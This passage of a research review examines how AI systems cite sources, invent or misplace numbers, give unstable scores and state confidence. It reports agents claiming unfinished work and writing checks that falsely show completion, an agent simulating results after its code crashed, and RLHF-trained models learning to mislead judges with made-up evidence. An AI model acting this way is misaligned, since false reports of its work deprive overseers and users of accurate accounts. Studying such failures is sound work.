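| Sentence | Citations | Citations that support at least part of it | Fully supported? |
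|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 2 (each covers half) | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 1 (covers half) | No |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Precision is 6/10, or 60%, and recall is 4/8, or 50%. Deleting the four useless citations would raise precision to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% because half the sentences would still lack full support.

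The result depends heavily on how the scorer treats partial support. If a citation counts only when it supports the whole sentence by itself, both citations for sentence 3 fail, and so does the useful one for sentence 5. Precision for the same answer then drops from 60% to 30%.

Neither measure shows whether the answer is true. A sentence that accurately repeats a false statement from a web page counts as supported, and a true sentence with no citation lowers recall.

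In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu and colleagues had people judge answers from four early search chatbots on both measures. Precision averaged 74.5% and recall averaged 51.5%. Bing Chat had higher precision than NeevaAI (89.5% against 72.0%) but lower recall (58.7% against 67.6%). Researchers still quote the averages, for instance in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), but the figures describe products from early 2023.

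### Audits of deep-research systems

Onweller and colleagues took their research questions from two public test sets. A program extracted each claim and its citations from the reports and fetched the cited pages. Another model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it backed the claim. People reviewed 50 to 100 of these judgments to calibrate the second test. These are the results for seven of the 14 models:

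| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page backs the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column is close to citation precision, but the scoring was strict. The judge compared each claim with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined two pages could fail twice. A citation at the end of a passage also applied to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. If the judge was uncertain, the citation failed.

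The sample may also be smaller than the paper's total of 130 questions. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth (83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, for example), which suggests that each model answered only about 30.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on two of the models' *tool calls*, which are single uses of a tool such as web search. At higher limits, the links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic, but they backed a smaller share of the claims. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% with a limit of two calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 80%, 74% and 58%.

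They attribute the drop to information overload, which fits the finding that agents make more mistakes when they combine several pages. However, their scoring penalises sentences that draw on several sources, and a model that searches more probably writes more such sentences, so the true drop may be smaller. The scores for two calls may also be based on very few citations.

Other audits give different rates. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that Du and colleagues published in 2025, includes a citation test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that accuracy on this test ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues used questions from the same set and got much lower figures, so the scoring rules and the choice of models must matter a lot. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit,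 2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across search chatbots and deep-research systems. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Hirsch and colleagues measured recall in the three open-source systems that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. AI-Q had a recall of 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. On a larger set of 50 tasks, AI-Q had a recall of 64.5% and a precision of 87.6%, so most of its citations were good, but more than a third of the sentences that needed support lacked it. A model did the judging here too. When people labelled the type of error in 50 sentences, the automatic method agreed with them on 76%.

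Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other added an instruction not to use information without citations. Each change raised recall by about five percentage points, and precision rose to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so the improvement in recall could be partly due to chance.

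None of these audits tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Legal research tools

Legal research companies let their AI tools search large collections of court decisions and statutes, and some advertised that this kept the tools from hallucinating. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024), a preregistered study, tested the company's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They hallucinated less than GPT-4, but a lawyer who trusts such a tool could still cite a real case in a court filing for something the case does not say.

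This rate can't be compared directly with citation precision because it covers every kind of hallucination and is measured per answer, not per citation. If an answer has ten citations and each independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, the answer has a 26% chance of containing at least one bad citation. An error rate of 17% to 33% per answer is therefore compatible with quite high citation precision. The tools may also have changed in the more than two years since the study.

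### News answers

For their study, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with 22 news organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, each organisation asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 standard questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. They were well placed to find errors because the prompts asked the chatbots to use the journalists' own organisation as a source where possible.

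Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had a significant problem with sourcing. The sourcing figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The three assistants other than Gemini averaged about 18%.

These figures cover more than unsupported citations, because the sourcing category also includes answers that gave no sources or made false claims about where information came from. Both problems mostly affected Gemini. The unusual prompt may also have caused some errors, such as Perplexity wrongly telling the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla.

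Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotations. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed quotations to a trade union and the city council, but the articles it cited did not contain them. It also reworded a real quotation from the union's leader and kept the quotation marks.

### Whether readers notice

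No study seems to have directly compared how often readers notice that a real source doesn't support a claim with how often they notice that a source doesn't exist. Indirect evidence suggests that the first error is harder to notice, at least for readers who check. Readers who never click through to links will miss both errors, and Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

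Readers can spot a missing citation by looking and a dead link by clicking, but a citation to a real page that doesn't back the claim passes both checks, and often a quick look at the page too. Onweller and colleagues found that 93.7% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% led to a page that backed the claim. If every page that backed a claim was also on topic, about 46 in every 100 citations were on topic but did not support the claim. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was about 19.

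A link can be dead without being fabricated, though. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a model that gave a link from its training data to a government website that had since shut down. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried about the opposite mistake, because chatbots had invented links to its site and readers might think it had removed the articles.

Checking whether a source supports a claim also takes much longer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four search chatbots and found that those with citations had nine on average. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 14 of 21 participants said the extra work of verifying answers was a problem. Even a journalist at the Swiss broadcaster SRF found it nearly impossible to verify an answer from ChatGPT about China's exports, because many of its figures did not appear in either of the two sources it cited.

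The graduate students who labelled sentences for Hirsch and colleagues spent about ten minutes on each. At that pace, nine citations would take an hour and a half, though the students had to search everything the agent had received, which is more work than reading one page. Even after training, they disagreed on some sentences, and their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

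A report's overall quality doesn't reliably show whether its citations support its claims. TrajectoryKit's citations supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed support, but its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on DeepResearch Bench's quality measure.

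## Invented and misplaced numbers, scores and rankings

Models also get numbers wrong in at least four ways. Suppose a model writes that the imaginary Brenholt K2 kettle boils a litre of water in 2 minutes 40 seconds.

- The model may half-remember a figure from its training data, where the time was 2 minutes 20 seconds.
- It may never have seen a time for this kettle, and write one that would be normal for any kettle.
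- It may have taken a real time that belongs to the older K1.
- It may also add a score, such as 8.7 out of 10 for build quality, although nobody has ever rated the kettle's build quality.

Anyone with a stopwatch can find the correct boiling time, but the build-quality score has no correct value until someone defines the scale.

### Half-remembered figures and plausible guesses

It is hard to tell whether a model half-remembered a figure or guessed it. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models about a dissertation, each gave a wrong year, and either could have been the cause.

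There is some indirect evidence for faulty memory. *Benford's Curse* (2025) describes Razeghi and colleagues' earlier finding that models do better on numerical tasks when the numbers are common in the training data. This resembles Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 gives more accurate references for frequently cited papers. What a model has learned can also override a figure it is given. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), which proposes a way to tie displayed numbers to a database, cites a test in which a model given an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to a different value.

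The evidence for guessing comes from models that produce figures nobody gave them. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared a base model with versions further trained on financial material. The base model gave unsupported currency figures in 5.4% of 240 test outputs, compared with 82.5% for the first financial version. Adding training on numerical skills raised the rate to 90.8%. Financial writing is full of exact sums, so these versions probably learned that such writing needs figures without learning which ones.

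Guesses may also reflect patterns in the training data. Under Benford's law, many real-world collections of numbers have far more values beginning with 1 than with 9. *Benford's Curse* links some wrong numbers to a similar bias towards particular digits.

### The *Into the Unknown* benchmark

The evidence for misplaced numbers is much better, because AI research agents leave behind the files from their experiments. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 15 open research problems from 10 scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to one of the scientist's own papers. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, for a total of 135 submissions. The agents had the original code and data, internet access and no time limit.

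OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times against criteria that the scientists had reviewed. 21 submissions passed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' requirements. A submission failed the check if it failed a single criterion. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, 31 would have passed, but six of the nine agents would still have had no passes.

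In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two submissions presented hard-coded values (typed into the program) as computed results.

Agents often missed these problems because their own checks were too lenient. Lee and colleagues found this in 58 of the 64 submissions whose working records they inspected by hand. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then wrote a program to check that everything had run. The program used the same incomplete schedule, so it reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete.

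### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 judgments from the benchmark, criterion by criterion. Across the submissions, 469 of 2,376 integrity criteria failed. Criteria comparing the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, those on whether numbers could be traced failed 38%, and those on hard-coded values failed only 1%. In a typical failure, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

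The pass rate depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, and it passed 12, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best results, so bias in GPT-6 Astra towards OpenAI's agents is unlikely to explain the ranking.

They then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 real claims. The agent's files supported 158 of them. Another 47 matched a value in the files that belonged to something else, and 6 matched nothing. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, were in the agent's own files. Adjusting for how they chose the sample lowers this to 81%, which is the source of their estimate of about four in five.

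These are some of the mismatches they found:

| The paper reported | The matching value was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different version of the experiment |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the older method used for comparison |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| An experimental result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

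A simple search of the files for each number accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the first sample and 87% in the second.

The four-in-five estimate is less certain than it looks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported numbers to create values that were certain to be wrong, and 88% of those also appeared somewhere in the files. At that rate, if the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have matched something in the files by chance, and 47 did match. The altered values were close to reported ones, so they may match more often than invented numbers would. But the number of matches alone cannot show that an agent copied a number from the wrong place.

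The details of the matches are better evidence. If a paper gives the older method's score as the new method's, a mix-up is a more natural explanation than chance. But the overhead multiplier of 1.57 that matched a running time in seconds could easily be a coincidence. Misattribution is probably common in these papers, but its exact share is unclear.

### A checker that traces numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that looks for the particular result a number is supposed to describe. It works in four steps:

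1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the words around it. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
2. It looks in the result files for entries that round to the same value.
3. It compares the words around the number with the words that label each matching entry.
4. It repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly different numbers, called decoys.

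The score in the third step is:

score = shared words ÷ (√words in either text × √words around the number)

Suppose nine distinct words surround the number, the entry's label has six, and four appear in both. The two texts then contain 11 distinct words, and the score is 4 ÷ (√11 × √9), or about 0.40. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry of 0.87487 whose label also mentioned half-chain entropy. The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the program certified the number. The result of 0.1000 in the table above matched 24 entries, but the best match scored only 0.11.

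The program certified 85 of the 211 real claims, and 78 of those certifications matched the human labels, a precision of 92%. In papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable.

However, it certifies only about 23% of claims. Among the claims it did not certify, an estimated 72% in the first sample and 57% in the second were traceable. A person therefore needs to check an uncertified number rather than assume it is false. Certification also shows only that a number matches a recorded result, so a certified number may still come from a flawed experiment.

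Given the same evidence as the human labellers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable claims, more than the program did. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, while the program accepted 7.

When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 submissions, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. The submissions included only four papers by GPT-6 Astra. The program certified 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity highly. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked mainly the headline results.

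### Results without an experiment

Agents sometimes report results that no working experiment produced. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Often the code had crashed and the agent then generated simulated results, even when instructed not to fabricate any.

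Some of these numbers looked wrong to an expert. One human reviewer pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. An AI judge that could also read the code and logs found more cases than the human reviewers did.

The 80% rate in the paper's abstract is easy to overinterpret because it comes from ten tasks and one agent. The 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten is about 44% to 97%. Newer agents seem less likely to make up results outright, since only two of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* presented hard-coded values as computed ones. But half of the 135 submissions claimed work that the agent had not completed, and the two benchmarks used different tasks and definitions.

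### Scores that change on repetition

People often ask models to rate things such as essays, products or other models' answers. Repeating the request is a simple way to test how reliable a score is.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. About 55% of the variation in scores came from differences between the questions, and the other 45% was noise that appeared when a model scored the same answer again. On a separate measure of reliability, noise made up 23% of the variation for GPT-4.1-mini and 42% for GPT-4o-mini.

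Repeated judgments also varied a lot in other tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), the three scores given to each of 312 computer-generated tables agreed in 68.6% of cases, but the largest difference was 25 points. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases on a test of chatbot answers.

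Some scores are much more stable. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read comments from 11,020 people and predicted how each had rated an experience. In three runs, it gave the same prediction every time for 80.9% of these people, but its predictions agreed with the actual ratings only 67% of the time.

Essay marking shows the same gap between consistency and accuracy on a larger scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, at least three times each. Each model needed only one or two readings to produce a reproducible score. But the models' average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Sonnet 4.5's marks were 133 points higher than Sonnet 4.6's, so switching to the newer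 model could lower a student's mark.

The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and these marks contain errors of their own. Those errors don't affect the 219-point spread, which is how far the models disagree with one another.

### Ten scores for one kettle

Suppose someone asks a model ten times to rate the Brenholt K2 out of 10, and gets these made-up scores:

8.1, 8.2, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.1, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.0

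The mean is 8.1 and the standard deviation is 0.08. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 8.04 to 8.16, which looks impressively precise. Now suppose that a panel of trained testers, using a published scale, gives the kettle 6.2. The model's scores are 1.9 points too high on that scale, and asking again barely helps:

typical error = √(bias² + standard deviation² ÷ number of scores)

With one score, the typical error is √(1.9² + 0.08²), or about 1.902. Averaging ten scores lowers it only to about 1.900, because averaging reduces the random part of the error, which was already tiny, and leaves the bias.

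The confidence interval also estimates the average score that this model would give if someone kept asking, not the quality of the kettle. Ten answers from one model may all repeat the same mistaken impression, so they shouldn't be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence, as reports from ten owners who each tried the kettle would be.

A developer can reduce the spread without making the scores better. Part of the variation comes from the temperature setting, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. When Sunkavalli set the temperature to zero, one model gave identical scores every time, but no model's average score changed by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

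If repeated scores vary widely, a single score is unreliable. Scores can also be consistent and still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures agreement between repeated scores separately from agreement with people.

Using human ratings to adjust a model's scores can correct some of its bias. Sunkavalli gives an example with a pass mark of 600 and Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest markers. Before the adjustment, 56% of all the essays had a passing mark from humans but a failing one from the model. Adjusting the model's scores with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing marks from humans.

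### Ranked lists

Rankings can change between runs too. In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026, *Ask Again*) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions. They sent each question to each chatbot 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for a total of 60,000 responses. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time.

The number of runs needed depends on how close the top two items are. In about seven out of ten cases, one item clearly led, and eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. When the top two were close, eight runs were enough to identify the one that led more often only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

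Product recommendations seem to vary even more. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) measured the overlap between two answers as the number of products in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.42 for Google's AI Overview, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.18 for ChatGPT. If each answer listed five products, two answers would share roughly three products for AI Overview, two for Gemini, and one or two for ChatGPT.

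Pooling many answers gives more stable results. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), 50 brands' shares of recommendations in one set of runs had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares in another. Pooled answers can therefore show which brands models recommend most often, but frequent recommendation is not evidence that a brand's products are better.

A list can be stable without being right or complete. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity named the same three other sports in every answer. All these answers may be acceptable, since the question didn't ask for the most popular sports. But a user who saw only one chatbot's list could easily mistake its order for a ranking that somebody had compiled.

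Rankings based on AI-generated scores can also look more exact than they are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, repeated its automatic scoring ten times. The confidence intervals were narrow but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so the paper recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

### Stated confidence

Models can also attach a percentage to an answer, such as "I am 90% confident". Unlike a score for build quality, this number is easy to test over many answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers commonly use two measures:

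calibration gap = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and gets seven right. Its calibration gap is 20 percentage points and its Brier score is 0.25. If it had stated 70% each time, the gap would have been zero and the Brier score 0.21.

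ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of these were nearly impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

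The tie with the volunteer makes the models' confidence look slightly better than it was, because the Brier score also rewards getting more answers right. Gemini was correct 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, their scores would have been 0.143 and 0.208. The volunteer improved on that baseline by much more, so the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. This was only one person, though.

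Calibration also varies between newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material.

The gap can be far larger on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after an audit, its stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because it would tend to pick ones whose difficulty it underestimates.

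Even so, its percentages carried some information. About 71% of the time, a problem that it solved had a higher stated chance than one it failed to solve. Someone deciding which conjectures to try first could use that ordering, but a rating of 80% did not mean that it would solve such problems four times in five. It solved three of the eight problems that it rated between 80% and 89%.

### "Eight out of ten" as a way of speaking

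A score like "8 out of 10" may not be fabricated, even if nothing was measured. A person who gives a film eight out of ten is saying that it is very good but not perfect, and nobody takes the number for a measurement. If a model's score works the same way, it is part of the judgment, not support for it.

This is a reasonable reading of many scores, especially when the user asked for one. But when a person gives something eight out of ten, the score expresses an opinion they hold, and it is less clear that a model's score does. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model stating its confidence is producing more text, and that it has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right. On this view, the number may express very little.

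The evidence is mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of seven leading models was uninformative in tests, but it also cites work suggesting that models compute a confidence signal while they answer. The conjecture study found useful information in the order of the percentages, though not in their size. A score that changes little over repeated requests may also reflect a stable assessment, even if it is wrong.

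If readers can replace a number with words without weakening the answer, such as "8 out of 10" with "very good", they can safely treat it as a manner of speaking. This is usually true when the model presents a whole number as its own rating and nothing depends on the exact value.

The reading fails when the answer depends on the number being a measurement. "It scores 9.2 out of 10" suggests that someone else gave the score, and the decimal suggests a scale fine enough to tell 9.2 from 9.1. Ranking one kettle above another by 8.7 to 8.4 relies on the same precision. So does a pass mark of 600, because a student who gets 590 fails. And if the model offers the score as a reason to buy the kettle, the score has to mean more than "I recommend it", because otherwise the model is only repeating its opinion.

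## Why models add support to conclusions they have already reached

A model asked to recommend a good kettle may cite an invented study or satisfaction survey that the user did not request. Models may invent support because the user asked for sources, because they reached a conclusion first and then wrote reasons to fit it, or because their training rewarded answers that look well supported. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same answer.

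### Complying with a request for sources

The wording of a prompt clearly affects whether models add references. OpenAI's o1-preview made up links mainly when a prompt asked for references, and the models in Naser's audit gave no formal citations when told to leave them out.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the effect of a request by changing only the prompt. Twelve open-weight models, nine post-trained and three base, answered 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation.

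With a neutral prompt, 34% of the post-trained models' answers contained at least one fabricated citation. The figure rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It was 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the increase. For the three base models, the figure fell from 9% to under 1%, mostly because they stopped citing anything. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, behaved like the post-trained ones.

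By contrast, the models cited sources less often when the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all 12 models, the share of answers containing a citation fell from 68% with the neutral prompt to 32% with this one.

Some of the increase arises because more citations give more chances for a fabrication. If each citation has an independent 34% chance of being fabricated, an answer with two citations has a 56% chance of containing at least one fabrication. The exact rates are uncertain because another model judged most of the citations. In a hand-checked sample of 150, it caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. An analysis with fewer corrections puts the rise at 32% to 57%. The models were small or medium-sized and had no search tools.

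Compliance also doesn't fully explain why a model invents references, because it could comply by giving the two it has learned and saying that it has no more. Not knowing which references are false may be only part of the reason it doesn't. Naboulsi trained a probe on one of the models, Tülu 3 8B, using the internal activity behind each citation. Given a fabricated citation and a real one, the probe picked out the fabricated one 89% of the time. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about which citations are false, although this doesn't show that the model "knows" which ones are.

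### Reasons written after the verdict

*Post-hoc support* is support that a model finds or invents after reaching a conclusion, so it played no part in producing the conclusion. The kettle answer opens with "The Brenholt K2 is the best electric kettle", and every later token depends on those words. A recommendation is usually followed by points in its favour. If the answer had opened by recommending the older K1, the same process would probably have produced a high score and a satisfaction figure for the K1.

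However, the order in which a model writes its verdict and reasons doesn't prove which came first. A model may plan ahead, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its rhymes, so a reason written after the verdict could still have contributed to it. The model could also have reached its verdict before writing any reasoning, even if the reasoning appears first.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped to produce it. Suppose a model has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and a search returns a page with the same information. If the model answers from memory and then attaches the page, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the answer would look the same if the model had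 taken it from the page.

Some systems are designed to write the whole answer first and then search for documents that support it. Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model also settles on an answer before finding support for it when it has the documents from the start. They gave Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, real user questions that Wikipedia can answer.

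The researchers took a short phrase that the model had attached a citation to, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence for anything, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the roughly two-thirds of cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

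The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited a planted phrase in one kind of document, not the share of ordinary citations it added after reaching an answer.

The test is also better evidence of word matching than of a conclusion reached in advance. A model could base its answer on one document and then cite every document that contains the right words. Cohere's prompt makes this likely, because it has the model write the answer without citations and then again with them. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document would be a more direct test. Wallat and colleagues list this test as a requirement for faithful citation but did not run it.

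A citation added after the model has reached its conclusion can still be useful. It works just as well for someone who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany, as long as the cited page is correct. But nine citations may lead readers to think that the model weighed nine sources before reaching its conclusion, when it may not have.

Researchers have found the same problem in models' written reasoning. An early demonstration was *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that in this work, adding text that hinted at a particular answer shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Later work on models trained to reason at length found cases in which a model used a hint but denied seeing one.

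*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This seems right when an explanation is only incomplete. A shopper explaining why they chose a kettle may forget the advert they saw, but the reasons they give may still have influenced the choice. The argument applies less well to fabricated support, because a model cannot have based its judgment on a study that does not exist. At most, the invented text influenced what the model wrote after it.

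Almost any invented study that follows a verdict is post-hoc, but that doesn't explain why the model adds support when it could stop after giving the verdict.

### How ratings could reward the look of evidence

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common kind of post-training. It could encourage false support without anyone intending it:

1. The model writes two answers to a question, and a person picks the better one. The person has limited time and cannot look up every source.
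2. Developers train a reward model on many of these choices. If people tended to pick answers with citations and exact figures, those features raise the score it gives.
3. The developers adjust the original model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. It produces more citations and figures, whether or not they are real.
4. The developers may collect new ratings on the new answers and repeat the process.

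A reward model usually relates its scores to people's choices with this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one cites a trial and people pick it 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score that answer about 0.41 higher. If the reward model's only input is the text, an invented trial adds the same 0.41 as a real one. The model being trained on these scores can invent a trial for any claim, even when it has learned of no real one to cite.

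Occasional checks may not remove the incentive to invent citations. Suppose, for illustration, that raters look up one citation in ten, and that a false citation lowers an answer's score by 2 points if they check it and raises it by 0.41 if they don't. Adding one then raises the score by 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 2, or about 0.17 points on average. Raters would have to check about 17% of citations to cancel this gain.

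### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of training and measured its effect on human judges. They first trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, to imitate people's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it.

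They then applied RLHF with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. In a separate programming test, they rewarded programs for passing two very simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs this way.

Thirty-five hired readers judged the passages, and ten students judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten.

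| Test | Change in answers judged correct | Wrong answers judged correct before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three tests. Models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for being correct did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The cause therefore seems to be the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

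The time limit made checking very difficult because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Experts with more time would probably have caught more errors, but ordinary users often spend even less time on an answer.

The models made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found it more convincing afterward. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Wen and colleagues do not report whether the models made up evidence more often after RLHF.

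In one example, the trained model argued that open-access journals would increase publishers' funds. Its evidence included a 2008 estimate, credited to Robert Kiley and colleagues, that open access would add $25.8 million a year, or 0.03%, to Australia's GDP. A reader agreed with the answer and mentioned the statistics as a reason. But if $25.8 million were 0.03% of Australia's GDP, its economy would have been $86 billion, less than a tenth of its actual size at the time.

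### Claims that stop following what the model has learned

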